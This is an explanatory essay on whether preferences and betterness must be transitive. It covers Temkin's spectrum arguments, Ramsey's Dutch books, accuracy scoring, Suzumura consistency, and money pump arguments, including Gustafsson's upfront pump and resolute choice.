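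This is also Temkin's answer to Broome. Broome can use "better than" for a relation that is transitive by definition. But in another sense, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B, given every factor relevant to comparing them. Whether this relation is transitive depends on whether the relevant factors change from pair to pair, and we can't determine that from what the words mean. Temkin seems right, because even if English speakers used "better" only for a transitive relation, we could still ask which of two pains we have more reason to avoid, and the answers might form a cycle.

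It is less clear that essentially comparative value gives us any reason to expect cycles. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield calls one person "more fleepish" than another if they are at least two inches taller. Among people of 70, 71 and 72 inches, the tallest is more fleepish than the shortest, but the middle one is not ranked against either. Nobody has a degree of fleepishness of their own, yet the relation is transitive. Value could be comparative in the same way without any cycles.

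One person is "more ertnog" than another if they are at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if they are heavier. Suppose three people have these measurements:

- Kim: 70 inches, 200 pounds
- Lee: 71 inches, 180 pounds
- Max: 72 inches, 160 pounds

Kim is more ertnog than Lee, Lee is more ertnog than Max, and Max is more ertnog than Kim. These comparisons form a cycle, even though each depends only on the heights and weights of the two people compared. The spectrum of pains has much the same form. Duration decides the comparisons between neighbouring pains, while intensity decides the comparison between the two ends.

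Handfield also considers whether betterness might depend on which options are available. Temkin discusses a case of Derek Parfit's with three possible populations. In A, everyone is very happy. A+ adds people whose lives are modest but worth living. B has the same people as A+, all equally well off, with more well-being in total but less for each of the original people. Temkin suggests that when only two of the populations are available, B is better than A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is better than B. Handfield replies that each comparison involves a different set of options, and that the ranking may be transitive when all three populations are available.

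If rankings depend on which options are available, we can't carry a conclusion from one choice to another. Temkin's example is a car buyer who narrows seven models to one by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser. This method makes sense only if a discarded model can't be better than a later winner. Handfield thinks we can manage without carrying conclusions over. If the ranking is transitive within each set of options, any finite set still has at least one option that is no worse than any other, whereas a cycle within the set could leave no such option. Handfield adds that if rankings shift with the options, A might be better than B in one set and worse in another, which threatens the asymmetry of betterness. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin maintains that betterness is still asymmetric on the essentially comparative view.

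Handfield prefers to accept that some outcomes are unranked, as many philosophers already do. On the spectrum of pains, this could mean that at least one life is neither better nor worse than its neighbour, nor equally good. That avoids the cycle, but it contradicts the usual answer to Temkin's first question for that pair.

### From "better" to "prefer"

Even if Broome is right that betterness cannot form a cycle, preferences might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes a preference, which belongs to some agent, from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. A smoker can prefer having a cigarette to going without while judging it worse. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) observe in *Consequences of comparability* that people can also prefer an option without having decided whether it is better. Someone who thinks one job has an even chance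 of being much better than another, and is otherwise slightly worse, can sensibly prefer the first job without judging it better.

But if preferring one thing to another is just judging it better, and betterness is transitive, the academic's three judgments contradict each other, as Sam's beliefs about the library do. She can still hold all three, just as someone can wrongly believe that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea taller than Cath, and Cath taller than Ann.

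Dorr and colleagues argue more directly, from the claim that to prefer x to y is simply to like x more than y. It sounds incoherent to say "She likes the vanilla more than the chocolate, but she doesn't prefer it", and many languages express preference with a comparative. The usual Irish for "I prefer tea to coffee" means, word for word, that tea is better with me than coffee. If "likes more" obeys the logic of comparatives, then everyone's preferences are transitive, even irrational people's, and nobody has ever had a preference cycle.

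That would make the academic's cycle a contradiction, but it would also leave nothing to criticize her for, since nobody could have cyclic preferences. Dorr and colleagues could say that she is mistaken about one of her preferences, since they think people don't always know what they prefer. But "likes x more than y" can also mean that when she considers x and y, she typically likes x more. Dorr and colleagues set this reading aside as irrelevant to decision theory. On this reading a cycle is possible, as it was with the planets. The reading fits the academic rather well, since title matters most to her when the salaries are close and pay matters most when they are not.

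In revealed preference theory, "prefer" has a third meaning, which is to be disposed to choose. Dorr and colleagues doubt that this is an ordinary meaning of the word, but they accept that such dispositions need not be transitive. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, quotes Sen as accepting either "choose" or "be better off with" as the meaning of "prefer", provided that nobody uses both meanings at once. The economist Michael Mandler, whom Yasgur discusses, argues that the standard defence of the axioms does use both, because it treats preferences as choices when defending completeness and as judgments about welfare when defending transitivity. An argument from the meaning of "prefer" therefore has to use the same meaning throughout, and if "prefer" means "choose", preferences can form a cycle.

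### Davidson on having preferences at all

In essays from the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson claimed that rough transitivity is part of what it takes for a person to have preferences. His argument doesn't depend on the grammar of comparatives. It relies on an analogy with length, which we can compare by laying rods side by side. If three rods came out in a cycle, each longer than the next, we would suspect that a rod had stretched or that we had done the test badly, rather than conclude that "longer than" is intransitive. But if rods of every kind kept coming out in cycles, we would have no use for the idea that they have lengths. Davidson thought that transitivity is therefore part of what it takes for there to be lengths to measure, and he thought the same of rough transitivity and preferences.

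The reason lies in how we attribute preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson counts behaviour as an action when the person's beliefs and desires both cause it and make sense of it. We can't observe these attitudes one at a time, so we look for a set of them that makes sense of what the person does as a whole. If someone's choices among jobs, meals and routes to work formed cycles wherever we looked, no set of preferences would make sense of them, and Davidson would say we had no grounds for attributing preferences to that person.

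When someone's preferences are mostly transitive, we can recognize an occasional cycle as a lapse, or as a change of mind between choices. Davidson found such cycles in his experiments in the 1950s, in which people faced the same choices over several sessions. Some of the early choices formed cycles, but these gradually disappeared even though the subjects had learned nothing new about the options. He took this to suggest that they had stable values from the start and got better at acting on them.

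Davidson's claim limits how many cycles a person can have, and the academic has only one. Her other preferences may all be transitive. So the claim doesn't make her cycle a contradiction. It also gives her no reason to change her mind, because she counts as having preferences whether or not she keeps the cycle.

Even the limit is open to dispute. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) argues against the general assumption behind it, that to explain behaviour we must find the agent's reasoning rational, which typically includes having transitive preferences. The academic's case also makes this assumption look doubtful. Suppose she compares all jobs by one rule: take the grander title unless the other job pays at least $1,000 more. Her preferences might then contain cycles among hundreds of jobs, but we could explain each choice and predict the next. Davidson's argument is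 much more convincing for someone whose choices cycle without following any rule.

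## What do decision theorists mean by "consistent" preferences?

If the academic's cycle is not a contradiction, decision theorists who call it inconsistent must mean something else by the word. Their usage owes much to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, especially his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The essay is about partial belief, such as being 70% sure that it will rain. Ramsey called the laws of probability "laws of consistency", which extend formal logic from full to partial belief. He also said that anyone who broke the laws of preference, such as transitivity, would be inconsistent.

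These claims are connected because Ramsey measured beliefs by preferences between gambles. Suppose a person values three prizes at 10, 7 and 0. She is indifferent between getting the middle prize for certain and a gamble that pays the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in rain must be 0.7, because at that probability the gamble is also worth 7. Ramsey started from axioms about preference, including transitivity, and proved that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. So anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws has also broken an axiom of preference.

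This proof takes transitivity for granted. Ramsey's reason for accepting it was that a violator's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. We can see what he had in mind by supposing that a dean offers the academic two of her three contracts, lets her keep the one she prefers, and then offers to swap it for the third:

- If the dean starts with A and B, she keeps A and then swaps it for C.
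- If the dean starts with B and C, she keeps B and then swaps it for A.
- If the dean starts with C and A, she keeps C and then swaps it for B.

She can end up with any of the three contracts, depending only on the dean's order. A colleague who ranked them from best to worst would always get the best one.

That is a strange way to settle on a job, but it isn't a contradiction. The winner of a knockout tournament can also depend on the draw, and we don't call the results inconsistent. To criticize the academic, we have to add that a person's choices, unlike a tournament's results, should not depend on the order in which the options are compared.

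### A Dutch book

Ramsey added that a cunning bettor could "make a book" against someone who broke his laws, so that the person would lose whatever happened. Philosophers now use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant it to show.

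Here is a small one. Nora has these degrees of belief about a football match:

- Leeds will win: 0.5
- The match will be a draw: 0.4
- Leeds will avoid defeat: 0.6

Leeds avoid defeat exactly when they win or draw, and they can't do both, so the laws of probability require the third number to be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Suppose Nora thinks the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true equals her degree of belief in the claim, and she is willing to buy or sell at that price. A bookmaker sells her a bet on a win for 50 cents and a bet on a draw for 40 cents. He also pays her 60 cents for a bet on Leeds avoiding defeat. She has now paid 30 cents more than she has received.

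| Result | Nora collects | Nora pays out | Nora's total, including the 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds win | $1 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| Draw | $1 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| Leeds lose | $0 | $0 | −$0.30 |

If she had priced the last bet at 90 cents, she would have broken even. More generally, nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose degrees of belief satisfy the laws of probability.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that declining to bet would not remove the flaw in Nora's valuations, which the Dutch book only illustrates. Together, the bets on a win and a draw pay exactly what the bet on avoiding defeat pays, so they are the same thing under two descriptions. Nora values it at 90 cents under one description and 60 cents under the other, so the bookmaker can sell it to her at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one.

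Armendt calls this flaw "divided-mind inconsistency" and reads Ramsey's remark about the form of the options in the same way. On this reading, Nora's valuations are inconsistent whether or not they harm her. If an eccentric offered her a million dollars to keep them, she might do well to accept, but they would still be inconsistent. The flaw may also be small, or hard to notice in a complicated case, so having it doesn't prove that a person is foolish.

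This comes closer to logical inconsistency than anything else decision theorists call inconsistent. If a price is a judgment of what a bet is worth, Nora judges the same bet to be worth both 90 cents and 60 cents, and those judgments can't both be true.

### Must two bets be worth the sum of their prices?

The case against Nora has a gap because it assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of what they are worth separately. She priced the bets on a win and a draw separately, and we added the prices to get 90 cents for the pair. If she values the pair at 60 cents, she gives it the same value under both descriptions, so her mind is not divided. She would only be rejecting the assumption that let us add her prices.

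It is sometimes sensible to deny that. In an example of Armendt's, someone has $2 and needs to get home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He is willing to risk $1 on a die showing a six, to win $6, because if he loses he can still take the bus. He would accept the same bet on a five. But he won't take both bets at once, since losing both would mean walking.

The natural diagnosis is that dollars don't measure everything he cares about. If he loses a second dollar, he also has to walk. Ramsey remarked in 1929 that weighing payoffs by their probabilities would be the wrong rule if we measured utility in money. We can instead set the stakes in units of utility. Someone could still refuse the pair of bets because he thinks losing both would be worse than the sum of the separate losses. But Armendt points out that he should then also object to doubling the stake on a single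 bet at the same odds. He would be denying an assumption of the whole approach, that odds can measure his belief whatever the size of the stake.

Armendt doesn't present this reply as a proof, and it doesn't cover someone who values a pair of bets at more than the sum of their separate values. Expected utilities do add up, but that doesn't supply the missing proof, because decision theorists chose the axioms of utility theory partly to get that result, and a determined critic can reject one of them. (The philosopher Frederic Schick raises the same problem about adding values against the money pump.) Even the charge against Nora therefore needs a premise about value that isn't a requirement of consistency.

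The charge is harder still to bring against the academic, because she compares three different pairs of contracts and gives one verdict on each. She ranks A both above and below C only if preferring A to B and B to C already counts as ranking A above C. Ramsey classed both Nora's mistake and the academic's as violations of the laws of preference, but only Nora's looks like giving the same thing two different values.

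Susan Vineberg, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books, has a more general objection to the label. A person can violate the axioms of preference without having any attitudes whose contents cannot all be true, so it isn't clear that the violation is a kind of inconsistency. This seems right about transitivity. It is less clear that the objection shows Nora isn't inconsistent, if her prices are judgments about what the same bet is worth.

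### What replaces truth

Ramsey himself conceded that the rules of formal logic carry over to partial belief only when they are read as rules for believing consistently. They also have an objective reading, which does not concern anybody's beliefs. If every ferry is late and the Aurora is a ferry, for example, then the Aurora is late, whatever anyone thinks. This reading does not carry over because a degree of belief of 0.6 that Leeds will avoid defeat is neither true nor false, whatever the result.

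In a 1929 note that Armendt quotes, Ramsey explained the consistency of probabilities in terms of action rather than truth. He wrote that a theory is a set of propositions that contains everything it entails, and that it interests us because we might adopt it as all we believe, whereas a set of probabilities interests us because we might act on it consistently.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a partial substitute for truth that applies to degrees of belief. We can score each of Nora's numbers by its squared distance from 1 if the claim turns out true and from 0 if it turns out false, then add the three scores. If Leeds win, her total is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.57. The numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, which obey the laws of probability, would score 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54, which is closer to the truth. If Leeds draw or lose, Nora's numbers score 0.77 and the others 0.74. For any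 set of numbers that breaks the laws, another set is closer to the truth in every case. Nora can therefore know before kick-off that other numbers are closer to the truth than hers.

Preferences can be given a comparable score for accuracy only if they can be right or wrong. If preferring A to B meant judging that A is better, we could ask how close the academic's judgments come to the facts about which options are better. Otherwise, there are no facts against which to measure her preferences.

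### A logic of betting odds

In *Logic with numbers*, the philosopher Colin Howson (2007) tries to save Ramsey's comparison with logic by leaving preferences out of it. He treats the laws of probability as constraints on fair betting odds, with definitions of consistency and consequence modelled on those of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He rejects the common view that probabilities, understood as degrees of belief, need utility theory as their foundation.

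In propositional logic, a set of sentences is consistent if we can label every sentence of the language true or false, obeying the rules for those three words, so that every sentence in the set is labelled true. For betting odds, the labels are numbers from 0 to 1 and the rules are the laws of probability. A set of odds is consistent if we can extend it to such a labelling of every sentence. Nora's first two numbers pass this test. Every labelling that gives 0.5 to a win and 0.4 to a draw gives 0.9 to "Leeds will avoid defeat", so in this sense 0.9 follows from 0.5 and 0.4. No labelling fits all three of her numbers. If all the numbers are 0 or 1, the test is the ordinary one for consistency.

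On this approach the laws of probability are themselves a logic, and Howson says that this logic isn't meant to be a theory of rationality. This answers the common complaint that probability theory requires "logical omniscience". The laws give every logical truth probability 1, however long its proof, and no human being could be certain of them all. It would be unreasonable to require that certainty of a person, but this is not an objection to a logic, just as sums that nobody can do are not an objection to arithmetic. *Can logic be combined with probability?* (Howson 2009) extends the approach from formal languages to the full mathematical theory of probability.

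The drawback is that inconsistency, in this sense, no longer implies irrationality. We can show Nora that her numbers are inconsistent, but we need a further premise about how people ought to think to conclude that she ought to change them. Defenders of the axioms of preference have usually wanted the word "inconsistent" to imply that premise too.

Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, uses Dutch books to define incoherence by analogy with logical inconsistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no reinterpretation makes them all true. Similarly, Mahtani counts a person as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims being bet on. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a bet on "Leeds will win" and 60 cents for a bet on "Leeds will not win", where each bet pays $1 if its claim is true. Exactly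 one bet pays, so the person loses 20 cents, and this would still happen if "Leeds will win" meant that it is snowing in Oslo.

Nora's Dutch book doesn't pass this test as it stands. If "the match will be a draw" meant that it is snowing in Oslo, both bets she bought could pay, and she would make money. Her loss depends on the fact that no team both wins and draws a match, which is true because of what the words mean, just as no bachelor is married. To pass the test, we would have to put that fact into the wording, for instance by having her bet on "Leeds will not win, and the match will be a draw". On Mahtani's definition, the Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability still work, but the one for Reflection fails. Reflection is a principle that ties a person's present degrees of belief to the ones they expect to have later.

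### Suzumura consistency

An incomplete set of preferences can also sometimes be extended to a complete ranking. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition under which this is possible and called it consistency. It is now usually called Suzumura consistency, to distinguish it from other uses of the word in economics.

Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of "at least as good as" rankings contains a strict preference. In symbols, if

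X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≽ Xₙ,

then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. A person may go round in a circle so long as every step is one of indifference.

Suzumura proved that we can extend a person's preferences to a complete and transitive ordering if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. *Theory Szpilrajn*, which formalizes such results in the proof assistant Isabelle, defines "extend". The new ordering must keep every ranking the person already has and keep every strict preference strict. Without the second condition, we could "extend" even the academic's cycle by declaring all three contracts equally good.

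The theorem improves on a result of 1930 by the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn. As the overview *Suzumura‐consistent relations* explains, Szpilrajn had shown that transitivity is sufficient for such an extension. It isn't necessary, as an example from Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, illustrates. Think of it as a committee of four that has to rank three job candidates, X, Y and Z:

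| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |
| 4 | Y | Z | X |

The committee ranks one candidate above another if three members favour the first and only one favours the second, or if nobody disagrees. It therefore ranks X above Y (only member 4 dissents) and Y above Z (only member 3 dissents). It leaves X and Z unranked because members 1 and 2 favour X and members 3 and 4 favour Z.

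The committee's ranking is not transitive, since it puts X above Y and Y above Z without putting X above Z. But no chain of rankings leads back to its start, so the ranking is Suzumura consistent. We can extend it to the order X, Y, Z by adding that X is above Z, which overturns none of the committee's decisions. Whether the rule avoids cycles depends on the number of candidates, however. With four candidates and four members, it can produce one.

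The coffee drinker's ranking cannot be extended to a transitive ordering. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but strictly prefers the plain one to the sweetest. Any ordering that keeps the two indifferences ranks the sweetest cup at least as high as the middle one, and the middle one at least as high as the plain one. If the ordering is transitive, it must also rank the sweetest cup at least as high as the plain one, which contradicts the drinker's strict preference. The drinker has no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences, but does have a cycle made up of one strict preference and two indifferences.

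Suzumura consistency thus lies between transitivity and acyclicity:

| Preferences | Transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | No | Yes | Yes |
| The coffee drinker | No | No | Yes |
| The academic | No | No | No |

For a person who has a view on every pair of options, like the academic, Suzumura consistency requires exactly what transitivity does. Suppose someone with such complete preferences ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, but doesn't rank X at least as high as Z. She must then strictly prefer Z to X, which creates a cycle containing a strict preference. If instead a person has strict preferences but leaves some pairs unranked, and is never indifferent between two different options, Suzumura consistency requires only acyclicity.

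The condition is therefore most useful for people whose preferences have gaps. We can fill those gaps without violating transitivity exactly when the condition holds, and being able to fill them this way is part of what Jeffrey required. Bossert and Suzumura call it the weakest condition we can impose if preferences are to remain compatible with an ordering. They add that it protects a person from the classic money pump.

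### Extending a theory and extending a ranking

Logicians have a very similar theorem, Lindenbaum's lemma. We can extend any formally consistent set of sentences to a consistent theory that, for each sentence in the language, contains either that sentence or its negation. The first two ferry sentences, for example, leave open whether the Aurora is blue. We go through the unsettled sentences one at a time, adding each one if the result is consistent and adding its negation if not. One of the two can always be added consistently, because if both led to contradictions, the set would already have been inconsistent.

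The extension theorem for preferences has nearly the same proof. First we rank X at least as high as Z whenever a chain of rankings leads from X to Z. If the preferences are Suzumura consistent, this never turns a strict preference into a tie, because that would require a chain from the worse option back to the better one. Then we rank the remaining unranked pairs one at a time. *Theory Szpilrajn* includes a computer-checked proof that if a transitive ranking leaves two options unranked, we can put either one above the other and add whatever follows from that, without changing any existing ranking. For infinitely many options, it completes the process using Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory that logicians also use to prove Lindenbaum's lemma for very large languages.

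The analogy also covers consequences. A sentence follows from a theory if it belongs to every complete and consistent extension of the theory. Similarly, "X is above Z" follows from the committee's ranking because X is above Z in every ordering that extends it. If the committee had ranked X above Y but left Z out, nothing would follow about Z, because an extension could place it anywhere.

But the parallel holds only once we have chosen to extend preferences to complete and transitive orderings. In logic, we have an independent reason to care about extensions, because sentences with no consistent extension cannot all be true, and most people who assert sentences want them to be true. If a set of preferences has no extension to a complete and transitive ordering, it follows only that no such ordering agrees with it. Temkin, who takes seriously the possibility that betterness is not transitive,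 could accept Suzumura's theorem and still ask why a person's preferences should agree with a transitive ordering.

Gaps in preferences also differ from open questions. The ship Aurora has some colour even if our theory of the harbour doesn't specify it, and a complete theory would include it. But the person who cannot choose between saving the pyramids and saving the panda may have no ranking of the two to discover. Suzumura's theorem implies that she could adopt one without contradicting her other preferences, but that is no reason to think she should.

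A preference cycle also has no counterpart to explosion, by which one contradiction makes a whole theory useless. Suppose the academic is also offered a fourth contract, D, a one-year post at $3,000 that she ranks below the other three. Chains of her preferences lead from any of A, B and C to any other, and from each of them to D, but no chain leads from D back to A, B or C. The cycle prevents her from ranking A, B and C in order, but D still comes last.

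### Can a person reason to transitive preferences?

A mathematician who accepts some axioms can come to believe a theorem by deriving it from them. Broome has asked whether people can reason with preferences in the same way. For example, can someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has never compared A with C, reason their way to a preference for A over C?

When we reason with beliefs, we think about what we believe, not about the fact that we believe it. From "every ferry is late" and "the Aurora is a ferry", we conclude that the Aurora is late, and so come to believe it. It is hard to find a similar way for the colleague to reason with preferences. If he thinks "A is better than B, and B is better than C, so A is better than C", he has reasoned about what is better and reached a belief. He may still lack the matching preference, like the smoker who judges it better not to smoke. If he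 thinks "I prefer A to B, and I prefer B to C, so I prefer A to C", he has made a prediction about himself that may be false.

The colleague could conclude that he ought to prefer A to C because rationality requires it. Broome doubts that reasoning about what one's attitudes ought to be explains how we come to satisfy the requirements of rationality. A person can believe that she ought to have an attitude and still not have it. The colleague needs a step from the preferences themselves to a new preference, but on Dietrich and colleagues' account the content of a preference is a pair of options, which can't be asserted as a premise. Perhaps he can say to himself, "A rather than B, B rather than C, so A rather than C", but it is hard to tell whether that would be an inference or just a way of making up his mind.

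The academic has a further problem because she already prefers C to A, so she would have to give up one of her preferences. Logic doesn't settle which one, just as it doesn't settle which of the three ferry sentences to drop, though we can check at the harbour whether the Aurora is late. Savage reported that he never found it hard to reverse one of his preferences in such a case. If the academic finds it hard, there may be no fact she can check to decide which preference to reverse.

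## Does the money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

If no fact settles which of her preferences the academic should reverse, she may wonder why she should reverse any. The best-known answer is that her cycle lets other people take her money. It goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes first told the story of the three contracts and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their version, the academic is a man called Mr. S., who has the same cycle of preferences among the contracts (A has the grandest title, C the best pay), and a cynical department head makes the offers.

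The department head sees that Mr. S. prefers B to C, and lets him have B instead of C for a $25 bribe. Mr. S. then pays another $25 to get A instead of B. But he also prefers C to A, and the department head can arrange that too, for another bribe.

The story ends there. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he is back at C and has lost $75, and nothing in his preferences prevents another round. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. Davidson and colleagues used the story only to reinforce an argument they had already given. In a rational choice, they said, the chooser prefers no other option to the one selected, and Mr. S. can't make such a choice from the three contracts.

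### Foresight stops the standard pump

Mr. S. treats each offer as if it were the last. He doesn't know what is coming, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. In a fair test, the agent must therefore know about every offer in advance. But in 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who knows which offers are coming can refuse to trade.

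Gustafsson works through this objection with a slightly different series of trades. The academic starts with A, and the dean announces up to three offers:

1. Swap A for C.
2. Swap C for B.
3. Swap B for A-minus, which is contract A less a fee of, say, $20.

The offers stop as soon as she refuses one. The fee is small enough that she still prefers A-minus to B, and she prefers C to A-minus, just as she prefers C to A. If she considered each offer on its own, she would accept all three and end up with A-minus, although she could have kept A for free.

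With backward induction, she first works out what she would choose at each later step, and then chooses now:

- At offer 3 she would have to choose between A-minus and B. She would accept A-minus.
- At offer 2, accepting B would therefore lead to A-minus, and refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
- At offer 1, accepting C means that she ends up with C, and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

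She swaps A for C, refuses B, and stops. She has paid nothing and holds a contract she prefers to the one she started with.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The dean again makes three offers, but now he continues even if she refuses one. Each time, he offers to replace the contract she holds: A with C, C with B, or B with A-minus. She would accept any last offer, because she prefers the new contract in every case. If she has accepted the first offer and holds C, accepting the second leads to A-minus and refusing it leads to B, so she accepts. If she has refused the first offer and still holds A, accepting the second leads to B and refusing it leads to C, so she accepts. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A-minus, and refusing it leads to B. She prefers A-minus, so she makes all three trades and pays.

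The weak point is that she has to predict what she would do after refusing the first offer, although refusing it would be irrational. A person who has just acted irrationally might do so again. Suppose she expects that, if she accepted C and then refused B, she would irrationally refuse B again at the last offer. After accepting C, she could then keep it, and she would, since she prefers it to A-minus. The first offer is then a choice between C (accept) and B (refuse), so she should refuse it, and she pays nothing. The mistake she expects would happen only after she had acted irrationally by accepting C. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves in such cases.

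### A pump that ends when she accepts

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem. The academic holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for A-minus, then for B, then for C, stopping as soon as she accepts an offer. The table shows the reasoning backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | She keeps A | Accept |
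| 2 | B | She will end up with C | Accept |
| 1 | A-minus | She will end up with B | Accept |

She pays the $20 straight away, and the dean never has to make the other two offers. If she had refused all three, she would have kept A for free.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so she never has to trust herself after a mistake. We need only assume that she is rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at offers she can reach without having made an irrational choice. Gustafsson then argues by contradiction:

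1. Suppose she can reach all three offers without an irrational choice. At offer 3 she would accept C. At offer 2 she knows this, so she is really choosing between B and C, and it is irrational to refuse B. But refusing B is the only way to reach offer 3, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So it is irrational to refuse at offer 1 or at offer 2. Suppose she can reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. Then the irrational refusal must be the one at offer 2, and she would accept B there. At offer 1 she knows this, so she is really choosing between A-minus and B, and it is irrational to refuse A-minus. But refusing A-minus is the only way to reach offer 2, which is again a contradiction.
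3. So it is irrational to refuse A-minus, and she pays.

The dean can also raise the fee by adding offers to the front of the series, if taking the same sum off two contracts never changes which of them she prefers. Just before A-minus he offers C with a $20 fee, before that B with a $20 fee, and before that A with a $40 fee. By the same reasoning as before, she accepts whichever offer comes first. After 50,000 such rounds, the first offer is A with a fee of $1,000,000, which is two hundred years of her salary. No real academic's preferences would stay the same with fees that large, but Gustafsson's argument needs only that she pay something for what she could have kept.

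### The premises

Besides this limited use of backward induction, and the assumption that such a series of offers is possible, Gustafsson relies on four premises:

- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by walking away.
- **A preference survives a small cost.** Anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers some slightly soured version of X to Y.
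- **Decision-tree separability.** Whether an option is rational at some step depends only on what one can still reach from that step.
- **No rational luck.** If some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Someone who cares only about whole coins might prefer A to B by so little that they would not pay even one coin to trade B for A. Gustafsson proposes charging the fee only with some probability. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

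The premise about luck answers the objection that hardly anyone ever meets such a dean. A beam that would give way under a load is weak even if nobody ever loads it. The premise also means that the argument doesn't depend on the academic actually losing money. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences can have good effects. That may be true, but Gustafsson doesn't claim that they are bad for the people who have them.

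Unexploitability looks hard to deny, but Gustafsson has to word it carefully because someone with ordinary preferences can seem to violate it. Suppose an exploiter offers you one dollar after another, without end. You may stop whenever you like and keep the money, but if you accept every offer, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer seems worth accepting, yet accepting them all leaves you worse off than when you began. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you to accept them all. If it did, you would foresee accepting them all and refuse the first dollar. But wherever you stop, you pass up a sure gain, so he can't treat that as a sign of irrationality, and he condemns only paying an exploiter for what you already had.

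Perhaps the academic does nothing wrong when she pays. She can't count on keeping A, because she knows that she would swap it later, and A-minus is better than the B she would otherwise get. Gustafsson agrees that accepting A-minus is rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. She could keep contract A for free if she turned down the later offers, and her cyclic preferences are the reason she wouldn't.

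Brian Hedden, another philosopher, compares a person at different times to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who end up with an outcome that is worse for both even though neither is irrational. Gustafsson replies that this happens to the players because they want different things, whereas the academic has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she chose before. This seems right. Suppose several people took turns answering the dean's offers. If they shared an acyclic ranking of the three contracts, they could agree on the best one and get it for free, but if they shared the academic's ranking, no contract would be best.

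### Sticking to a plan

Schick also suggested that Mr. S. might notice the pattern after a few trades and stop paying. That would limit his losses in the 1955 story, but it doesn't help in the upfront pump, where the academic pays at the first offer and has no earlier trades to learn from.

Resolute choice, the remedy Edward McClennen defended in 1990, does help. It means adopting a plan and carrying it out, even at steps where one would otherwise choose differently. If the academic resolves to refuse every offer and sticks to it, she keeps A and pays nothing. But if she reached offer 3, she would have to refuse C although she prefers it to A. Separability makes that refusal irrational, because by then A and C are the only contracts she can still get, and her earlier plan is in the past.

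Gustafsson defends separability by asking how a resolute person manages to stick to the plan. She might change her preferences and no longer prefer C to A. But then she has given up the cycle to avoid paying, which is what the argument says she should do. Adopting the plan might instead make her unable to accept the later offers. But then she would have an extra option at the start, binding herself to refuse them, which isn't part of the dean's series. If we added it, the dean could charge so much for it that she would be better off without it. Or she might come to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, which changes how we should describe her options. Gustafsson doubts that merely having adopted a plan gives anyone a reason to care about it.

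The remaining possibility is that she keeps A while still preferring C, all things considered. Gustafsson calls this irrational. A defender of resolute choice can say that the plan gets her A instead of A-minus, which she prefers. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at offer 1 but isn't one at offer 3, where the alternative to keeping A is C.

The argument is most open to challenge here. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because its requirements apply to individual actions, not to whole series of them. To show that the academic is irrational, Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that refusing C at offer 3 would be irrational. If rationality merely permits her to be resolute, she can keep A without violating any of its requirements, despite her cyclic preferences.

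The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the same challenge in different terms. It describes someone with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings who looks at all the offers, picks an ending in which they haven't lost money, and makes the choices that lead to it. They may have to choose a topping they like less along the way, but they don't mind. The post criticizes separability for treating people as if they had no memory.

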